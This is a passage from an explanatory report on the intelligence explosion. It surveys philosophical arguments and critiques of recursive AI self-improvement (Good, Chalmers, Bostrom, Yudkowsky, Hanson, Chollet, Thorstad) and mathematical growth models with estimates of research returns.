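3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. If a person designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each new machine can do the same, so there will be an intelligence explosion.

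Chalmers's philosophical analysis, *The Singularity* (2010), spelled out the fourth step, which Good left implicit. This step is weaker than it looks, because large teams design computers. A machine could be cleverer than any one engineer and still be worse at design than ten thousand engineers working together. Its owners could make up the difference by running many copies of it, but the designer would then be a group rather than a single machine.

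The bigger gap is between the fourth step and the fifth. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, that successor designs one that is 5% more capable than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than 22% more capable than the first.

The argument also leaves out how long each step takes. If the first design took a year and each later one took twice as long as the last, ten improvements of 10% would take 1,023 years. Ord shows that, however large the improvements are, growth can't reach infinity by a definite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. When Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he tacitly assumed that the gains wouldn't dwindle and would keep coming quickly.

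### Chalmers's reconstruction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers tried to state the argument for an intelligence explosion so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His three premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that.

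He supports the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on people building the first human-level AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain in software has the same problem, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is more extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

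The third premise rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out a series in which successive gains in intelligence shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. If each generation is instead 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine.

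The timing of an intelligence explosion depends on a separate assumption about speed. Chalmers suggests that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than a brain. In an extreme case, each machine takes two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. Each design then takes half as much calendar time as the last, which leads to a finite-time singularity after four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would prevent this, but he sees little reason to think that human thought is close to those limits.

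The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. It can hold on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it, so Chalmers restricts the thesis to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by much greater intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves along with the first. Without that link, an explosion might be real but uninteresting, because programs could keep getting better at writing programs without getting better at medicine.

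Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles as follows:

| Obstacle | What would go wrong |
|---|---|
| Structural | Little intelligence is possible above the human level, people can't build anything above that level, or each gain is smaller than the last |
| Correlation | The ability that amplifies itself doesn't improve the abilities people care about |
| Situational defeaters | A war or other disaster stops the work, or energy, money or other resources run out |
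| Motivational defeaters | People or machines choose not to build successors, or prevent others from building them |

Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly, as something that stops people or machines from using their existing ability to build better systems. If the term covered anything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. He considers diminishing gains the most serious structural obstacle, but thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion. When he discussed prevention at the US military academy at West Point, cadets and staff doubted that their government would try it, because a foreign power might then build the machine first.

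The argument depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which has received surprisingly little attention. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, the speed of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, which is the effort each further unit of improvement requires. The prediction therefore depends on how optimisation power and recalcitrance change.

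For example, suppose an AI does all the research on itself, and its effort is proportional to its capability. At a capability of 100 it supplies 100 units of effort a year, and each further point takes two units, so it is gaining 50 points a year. The table shows how fast it improves later under three assumptions about recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance | Gain per year at level 100 | At level 200 | At level 400 |
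|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to capability | 50 points | 50 points | 50 points |
| Stays flat | 50 points | 100 points | 200 points |
| Falls in inverse proportion to capability | 50 points | 200 points | 800 points |

When recalcitrance rises, the AI puts in twice as much effort at level 200, but each point takes twice as much, so it improves no faster than before. Similarly, a drug company would find new drugs at a constant rate if its researchers got better exactly as fast as new drugs got harder to find.

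If recalcitrance stays constant, the AI's capability grows exponentially, doubling about every 17 months. An AI that learns by reading through a large library might grow this way until it runs out of useful books, if the thousandth book takes no more effort to read than the first and teaches as much.

Bostrom illustrates an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls. Under this assumption, capability becomes infinite after two years in the table and after 18 months in his own example. He justifies the assumption by supposing that computer systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, as Moore's law and better software might suggest.

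In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the effort was not constant, since by one estimate sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also doubts that computers became more intelligent at the rate they gained transistors. This is a strong objection to Bostrom's evidence, because the history of chips, if it shows anything about recalcitrance, shows that it rose.

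### Yudkowsky on brains and reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as an investment problem. The return on cognitive reinvestment, as he calls it, is how much extra thought an AI gets back when it spends thought on becoming a better thinker.

He introduces the idea with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started under the University of Chicago's sports stands in December 1942. The reaction would grow if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, was above 1, and die away if it was below 1. Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled in intensity every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If they had all come out immediately, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*.

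Yudkowsky doesn't offer the pile as evidence about AI. It does make clear that the size of each return and the time it takes are separate matters. He describes three possible outcomes:

- In an intelligence fizzle, returns are poor. Millions of copies of a mind like John von Neumann's get only a little more done than one copy.
- In an intelligence combustion, returns are just high enough to sustain growth. AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system matters much.
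- In an intelligence explosion, returns are high and quick. An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers, and improves enormously before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

His main evidence for the explosion comes from the evolution of the brain. Natural selection took roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If better brains had become exponentially harder to produce, the second stage should have taken far longer than the first.

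In Bostrom's terms, optimisation power stayed roughly constant, because greater intelligence did not help apes improve their own genes. Steady gains from constant effort suggest that recalcitrance was roughly flat. Yudkowsky points out that people went on to invent farming, science and computers even though they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

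The comparison with humanity is the stronger part of this case, though "steeper" could mean many things short of an explosion. The argument from fossils is weaker, and Yudkowsky himself calls his short version extremely oversimplified. The two-million-year span doesn't measure how strongly selection favoured intelligence. Steps that were easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers, or the reverse. There is also a selection effect, since any species able to ask about its own evolution must come from a lineage in which brains kept improving. And much of what *Homo sapiens* can do comes from language, which lets each generation build on the last. If acquiring language explains the leap, that gain might happen only once.

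### Hanson and Yudkowsky on one project against the world

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, steep rise in an AI's ability.) They disagreed mainly about whether one project could get ahead of the rest of the world.

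Yudkowsky thought a small team might find the right design before anyone else, and its AI might then improve itself so quickly that nobody had time to catch up. Hanson argued that most progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy. Because every project gets nearly all its tools from outsiders, he argued, a project that kept its discoveries to itself and relied only on its own work would fall behind the projects that traded.

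Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that planned to take over the world by using its tools to make better tools. He pointed out that Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s, when his team used computers to improve their own work on improving computers. Their inventions were brilliant, but other people adopted them and the team never pulled ahead. Yudkowsky replied that the process wasn't recursive enough, because the tools helped the team without changing the brains that did most of the thinking.

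The two men also disagreed about whether AI projects could use one another's discoveries. Hanson expected the projects to share or sell a great deal, whereas Yudkowsky thought their designs would differ too much for parts of one system to work in another.

Hanson has done better on this point so far. Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, and rival companies soon built their leading language models on it. But Hanson also expected a large stock of knowledge to matter more than a clever general design, and he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand. Developers have since had far more success with general methods that learn from data, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither result settles the main dispute, because people were still doing most of the research.

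Hanson's view allows for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky notes in his 2013 paper that Hanson has predicted the world economy could double in between a month and a year once software minds did its work. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Companies all over the world might share in that growth, but people would still have very little time to react.

### Vinding, Sotala and takeoff by a community

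The writer Magnus Vinding extends Hanson's argument in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*. He argues that the newest tools have always helped to build the next ones, and borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its chips on computers that contain its earlier chips, so better chips directly improve its ability to design new ones. Yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger.

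Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing AI software, progress would soon depend on making chips and generating power. Both depend on the rest of the economy, so he thinks asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can.

The Intel example shows that a feedback loop can exist without causing runaway growth, but it is weak evidence about a fully automated loop. Engineers were the slow part of Intel's loop, and faster chips did not give the company more of them. AI that could replace engineers would speed up that part too. Vinding's point about chips and power doesn't depend on the comparison with Intel and is harder to answer.

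Kaj Sotala, a researcher who writes about AI risk, discusses a broader argument from Vinding's book. The argument is that a human alone can no more build a computer than a chimpanzee can, because human achievements depend on tools and knowledge that millions of others have built up. Much of that knowledge is tacit, such as an oil worker's feel for the controls of a rig, and nobody has written it down for a machine to copy. An AI as capable as one person would therefore be far weaker than human society, and could get things done most easily by cooperating with people.

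Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, finds this argument compelling but thinks progress in AI has weakened it, because tacit knowledge is largely the ability to recognise patterns, and machines can learn patterns from data. He cites a DeepMind system that made power use in Google's data centres 15% more efficient, even though engineers had already worked hard on them. He also expects businesses to install more sensors and reorganise themselves around AI, as Amazon did when it let algorithms decide where to store goods in its warehouses. The AI then doesn't need to copy the old know-how. This is a good answer for warehouses and data centres, but reorganising every oil rig and hospital around AI would take a long time.

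Sotala then describes a way for AI systems to take off together, based on the work of J. Storrs Hall. At first, each AI does best by specialising and trading with others, including people. But if an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a human, waiting for a person to do a job could feel like a month and a half, when waiting for another AI to do it would feel like an hour. As more AI systems appear, they therefore have less and less reason to trade with people.

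Hall's scenario starts with AI systems equivalent to 30,000 humans and reaches the equivalent of about five billion a decade later, doubling roughly every seven months. A reader of Sotala's post objected that AI systems would still have to wait for factories and transport. Those delays rule out a takeoff in days, at least for anything that depends on new hardware, but not necessarily one that takes years.

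Good's reasoning does not require the designer to be one machine, so it can also apply to a collective. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), recursive improvement can run through a network of AI agents, people, automated tests and computing equipment. A hundred companies that sell one another their discoveries could form such a network, and its feedback loop could be faster than that of any single company.

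The number of participants in a takeoff matters a great deal for who ends up with power, but it doesn't determine the speed. Involving more AI systems in research doesn't guarantee acceleration either, since their work might improve one component without making the whole network better at research.

### The objections of Chollet and Thorstad

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, attacked Good's argument in a 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", and Yudkowsky replied the following month. Thorstad's criticism is narrower. He grants that intelligence is measurable and that machines might approach the human level, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow.

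#### Intelligence as one quantity

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because every mind fits a particular body, environment and set of tasks. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that almost all of those problems are random noise. The real world has regularities, and a mind good at finding them can do well at many different tasks.

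Chalmers's version of the argument, which does not rely on the concept of intelligence, is another answer to Chollet's objection. An AI that was good only at AI research could still start the self-improvement loop. The objection would then apply to the next claim, that a system which excels at AI research will excel at everything else.

#### A machine that designs a better machine

No human has single-handedly designed anything more intelligent than a human. Chollet thought that civilisation does such work over generations and that a brilliant individual adds little to it. This is a good objection to the fourth step of Good's argument if the machine has to work alone. But an AI can start with much of what civilisation has written down, and its owners can run thousands of copies.

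In October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero had learned the board game Go without human teaching, purely by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. However, the rules of Go determine the winner as soon as a game ends, while a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea works.

#### Gains that don't shrink

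Both critics are strongest when they argue that research has diminishing returns. Chollet observed that science already improves its own tools, yet has made roughly steady progress while the number of scientists and the power of their computers grew exponentially. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and a better angler does not replace them.

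Thorstad also shows that Chalmers offers little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers mentions that Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis as a plausible guess.

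Defenders also reply that growth can run away even as ideas get harder to find. This happens in several economic models, because each advance makes possible enough additional AI researchers to outweigh the difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats diminishing returns as an obstacle that an explosion has to overcome and might not. Chollet's evidence also comes from adding scientists whose brains were no better than before, so it may be a poor guide to what better minds would do. Thorstad doesn't claim that diminishing returns are decisive, but he thinks they leave defenders with a burden of proof that they haven't met.

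Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above about a hundred times as much. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in that ratio. Neither the rating nor the ratio measures how much better a machine is getting at AI research, so chess ratings are not evidence for or against the proportionality thesis.

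#### Steps that keep coming quickly

Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. However much engineers speed up the parts of a program that take nine-tenths of its running time, the program will never run more than ten times as fast if they can't speed up the rest. Some parts of AI development, such as mining materials and building chip factories, look hard to speed up.

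Yudkowsky answers this kind of objection by arguing that an intelligent system will look for a way round an obstacle. A shortage of chips gives it a reason to write software that needs fewer of them. That makes bottlenecks less rigid, though it doesn't show that there is always a way round them.

AI research could also speed up a great deal before a bottleneck limits it. Research at ten times the present pace would already count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition. Thorstad argues against a much larger event, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is right that this is an extraordinary claim and needs very good evidence. A tenfold acceleration that ends after a few years is a less extraordinary claim, and his objections are much weaker against it.

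### What argument alone can settle

Good's idea of machines that design better machines is coherent, and Thorstad says his objections don't make the singularity hypothesis physically impossible. But it is equally coherent to suppose that the series stops at 22%. To choose between the two, researchers have to find out how much more research a better AI does, how much harder the next improvement is to find, and how long each round takes, because the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't specify these quantities.

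## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

A mathematical model shows what follows from a given assumption about how research works, but not whether AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of how machines can learn from data, asked in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) what would happen once artificial computer scientists joined human ones.

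In a simplified version of his model, Ord supposes that AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers are programs, so they think twice as fast on computers that run twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers need that long to make and install new chips. The first four doublings take the same time as before, and every later one takes three months, so growth becomes exponential at 16-fold a year. After four years, when the original model reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are 512 times as fast.

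Solomonoff's own equations also include money. Computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the original research community, and proportionally faster as AI researchers enlarge it. If the yearly budget would buy, at the starting price, as many AI researchers as there are human ones, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving his equation again gives dates about a month earlier.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing keeps getting cheaper, which makes up for most of the cut.

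Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the computing power of a brain could match the world's computer scientists, and that they would cost $100 million by about 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would follow eleven years later, around 2036. He didn't expect anything to become infinite, but he thought a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community was very likely in those eleven years. Sandberg (2009) points out in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that the eleven years begin only when machines reach near-human intelligence, which cheap hardware alone doesn't guarantee.

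Solomonoff also assumed that discoveries never get harder to make. In his equations, doubling the number of researchers doubles how fast computers improve, however good the computers already are.

Hans Moravec tested how much the result depended on such generous assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he let people and computers both add to the world's knowledge, with the computers gradually overtaking the people. Knowledge first grows linearly, then goes through a period that could easily be mistaken for ordinary exponential growth, and then shoots up to infinity.

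Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size raised to some power. Any power above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, but the date depends heavily on the power. If a power of 2 puts the singularity one year away, a power of 1.1 puts it ten years away and a power of 1.01 puts it a hundred years away. A model that produces a singularity may therefore place it too far off for anybody now alive to need to plan for it.

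### The equation behind *r*

Most current models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is how fast that quality is rising, and *E* is the amount of research labour. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β, which rises with more labour and falls as problems get harder.

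For example, if λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the workforce raises it by only 41%. If β is 1, software that is twice as good improves half as fast with the same workforce, because the easy improvements have already been made.

As long as people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. If a company never hired anyone new, its growth rate would fall every year. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially because population growth has increased the supply of researchers.

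Full automation changes this, because the software becomes the labour. Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips, and better software halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many. *E* is now proportional to *A*, and substituting it into the equation gives:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate is now *c* × *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is above 1. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls.

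The new equation has the same form as Moravec's, with a power of 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this power *r*, but this report calls it *p* to avoid confusion with *r* = λ/β. The two quantities differ, but *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is.

Sandberg reviewed many growth models and found that even slightly increasing returns usually produce explosive growth. Equations with a singularity are therefore easy to write down, but they are evidence about the future only if their assumptions roughly describe real research.

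### Tenfold speed after seventeen months

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of statistical estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values *r* is about 1.39. (So is *p*, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The calculation uses 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability.

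| Doubling | Length in months | Months since the start | Speed of progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times the original |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 6th | 1.2 | 15.2 | 5 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11 times |
| 20th | 0.03 | 18.9 | 223 times |

Progress passes ten times its original speed during the ninth doubling, after about 17 months.

The twentieth doubling takes about 19 hours, and all the later ones together take less than three days. An endless series of doublings would finish just under 19 months after the start. In a model of this kind, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before infinity, so progress is ten times as fast as at the start when nine-tenths of the time has passed. Less than two months then remain before the model reaches infinity, so it must stop being true within that time.

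It could also stop being true much earlier. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far software can improve before that happens. They note that economists have checked equations like this one against growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the table.

The estimated λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would get 2.6 times as much done. In Jones's model, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Solomonoff would probably have found the higher value reasonable, since he expected the parts of one large machine to share ideas so completely that they would achieve far more than the same number of separate scientists. That may be true of some future machine, but it can't be established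 from an estimate based on human researchers.

The high λ also makes progress accelerate faster. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, *r* is still 1.39, but a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If λ were 1.01 and β were 1, progress would accelerate, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 49 years.

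### What happens when *r* is below 1

Suppose instead that λ is 0.8 and β is 1. Each doubling now takes 15% longer than the one before.

| λ | β | *r* | Months for nine doublings | When quality becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 | Just under 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 21 | Just under 26 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 41 | Never |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 75 | Never |

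With *r* at 0.8, software never stops improving. It still becomes 512 times as good in a little over six years, but by then it is improving at less than a third of its original rate.

These calculations all start from today's pace, so they leave out any sudden increase in the workforce when automation arrives. Chan and colleagues think that increase could be very large. For comparison, they suggest that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers.

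Suppose automation multiplies research labour by ten overnight, with λ still at 0.8 and β at 1. Progress becomes 6.3 times as fast, then slows, returning to its original speed after about 25 months. In the first year, software doubles in quality nine times, which would have taken almost three and a half years at the old pace. This would count as an intelligence explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition, even though *r* is below 1 throughout.

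The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that ten times as many researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. The value of *r* determines only whether the loop keeps accelerating without outside help, and the example still shows that a single large jump in research labour can be disruptive even if it doesn't.

### Improvement in separate rounds

The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, developers have to test a new algorithm and often have to train a new model with it before they benefit.

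In August 2026, Ord published an analysis in which AI improves in separate rounds. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. These steps are barely audible, so a continuous equation describes them well enough, but a round of AI development can last for months.

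Ord proves that, with separate rounds, quality reaches infinity at a definite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- Quality rises without limit as the rounds accumulate.

Extra success on one condition can't make up for failure on the other. Suppose the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. Their total length has no upper limit, so there is no singularity, even if the software improves by a fantastic factor each time. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to quality. (The total in that case is about a hundred years, which is another reason not to confuse "finite" with "soon".)

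If each generation takes a fixed time, quality can eventually grow faster than any exponential, but there is no singularity because quality stays finite at every date. For example, suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current quality. Starting from 1, quality goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in 15 months, with the number of digits roughly doubling each round. Under the continuous version of the same rule, where *p* is 2, quality becomes infinite after three months.

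Chan and colleagues' numbers also produce slower growth when AI improves in rounds rather than continuously. Suppose a new system appears every three months and each one does all the research for the next. After 18 months, when quality in the continuous model is about to reach infinity, quality in this version is only 18 times its starting level. It reaches about 380 times the starting level after 27 months, compared with 17 months in the continuous model. Growth accelerates in both versions, but the delay matters a good deal to anyone who has to respond to it.

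Ord distinguishes generation time, the length of one round of improvement, from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If early three-month rounds each double quality and later ones quadruple it, the doubling time halves but the generation time stays at three months. Doubling times can keep shrinking towards zero in this way without ever producing a singularity.

Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a floor. If each round after that improves the software by the same percentage, growth becomes a fast exponential, as in Solomonoff's model with a three-month minimum. He therefore sketches an explosion in phases. Progress starts at a human pace, accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, continues exponentially at machine speed, and levels off as the room for improvement runs out.

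Outsiders would therefore want to know the generation time. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for the large initial training run and for the later stage, when models practise on problems with checkable answers. He also warns against reading too much into rising growth rates. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would not take the measure to infinity in a finite time.

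### More researchers or better ones

All these results depend on what *A* measures. If it measures how efficiently AI runs, a higher *A* gives the developer more copies of the same researcher. Ord argues that the model then describes an explosion of labour or efficiency, and that the problem of modelling an explosion of intelligence itself is still unsolved. He regards the labour model as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

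Chan and colleagues consider a second case, in which better training methods produce a more capable system with the same chips. They get the same equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, to illustrate the problem. If research labour is a single quantity that can be added up, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. Efficiency gains alone might therefore produce less progress than the equation implies, because a million mediocre researchers could all fail to have the necessary idea. Capability gains might produce more, since a more capable system could find an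 idea that no number of weaker ones would.

Even a quantity that did go to infinity might not represent unlimited intelligence. Engineers sometimes measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, this average would become infinite, but its success rate would only have reached 100%. Other systems could still be faster or do much harder tasks.

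### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues identify four frictions that could weaken an intelligence explosion, but their equation includes only diminishing returns, through β and λ. A single λ may not describe a very large workforce well, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same concern.

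A shortage of compute or data can also slow progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this by themselves, because they make the compute for experiments and for training go further by the same factor, which leaves the experiments just as small relative to the largest runs. But it isn't clear that experiments have to grow like this. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and they may get better at it.

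The data constraint varies more between fields. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. AI research has the same advantage when a system can quickly test whether a change improves performance, but biology often lacks it because experiments on living cells take as long as the cells take to grow.

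Tasks that are hard to automate could also hold research back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI as able to do a rising share of research tasks, rather than all of them, while people do the rest. The human tasks then limit total research, even with unlimited AI labour. Under the paper's assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another, automating half the tasks could increase research capacity at most sixfold, and automating nine-tenths could increase it at most about 370-fold. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, the maximum increases would be only twofold and tenfold.

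An explosion in this model therefore requires both that software efficiency improve fast enough to overcome diminishing returns and that AI take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep raising the limit they place on progress. Greater efficiency isn't enough because more copies of a system can't do a task that none of them can do, while more automation alone just spreads the same computing power over more tasks. Gradual automation seems more realistic than a sudden switch to full automation, and a few tasks that are hard to automate need not stop the acceleration if their share keeps shrinking quickly.

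The last friction is work that takes a long time however clever the researchers are. The most important example is probably the large training run, which can last three months or more. Developers can sometimes improve an existing model instead of training a new one, and better algorithms can shorten the training needed to reach a given level. Chan and colleagues say that there is no direct evidence on how much time these methods can save. As the calculation with three-month rounds illustrates, slow training would delay the acceleration and prevent a literal singularity, but it wouldn't necessarily make progress manageable.

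### Software, chips and factories

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can improve only its software. AI could also help design better chips and build more of them, but these feedback loops take much longer than most software loops.

An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, while Ord estimates that replacing today's most advanced technology for printing circuits on chips would take decades. But he expects very short loops like scaffold rewriting to run out of improvements soon, because they don't change the model itself.

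A new chip design takes longer to put into use than a new model but less time than a new printing technology. Engineers have to test the design and a factory has to manufacture the chips before they can run AI researchers. Increasing chip production is even slower when it requires new factories.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Chip production is the slowest loop but has the highest estimate. One plausible reason is that if automated workers can copy an existing factory, production can double without researchers having to find a harder idea. The percentages are Forethought's judgements about whether progress would accelerate, not how soon. Forethought considers acceleration more likely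 still when all three loops operate together.

Feedback loops that would each fade alone can accelerate when combined. Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 1 for both software and chips. If only the software doubles in quality, the number of AI researchers doubles, and progress slows by 13%. If software and chips both double in quality, the same budget can run four times as many AI researchers. This multiplies the growth rate by 4^0.8, or about 3, while the harder problems halve it, so progress in both fields becomes about 50% faster.

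Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study links of this kind across the economy. In their model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, they automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that still require people don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

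The 5% figure suggests that robots wouldn't have to take over most of the economy first. But the six-year date needs the same caution as the 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example. By Ord's theorem, a real singularity would need infinitely many rounds within those six years, and the part of the process that depends on building chip factories can't speed up that much. The linked loops could still make growth much faster than it is today, but how much faster depends partly on how quickly people or machines can build things.

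## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, from the history of research done by people. For AI, most central estimates are above 1, the threshold for fully automated research to accelerate, but some reasonable changes to the method bring them below 1.

### Calculating *r* from past growth

Calculating *r* requires data over time on output, such as the efficiency of AI software, and on input, such as the number of researchers. If output has grown at a steady rate while the workforce expanded, the extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of the work. In that case, *r* is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. For example, if software doubles in efficiency every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, *r* is 2.

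The usual baseline is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It estimates that the research needed to sustain Moore's law increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, the figure Thorstad used against Bostrom.

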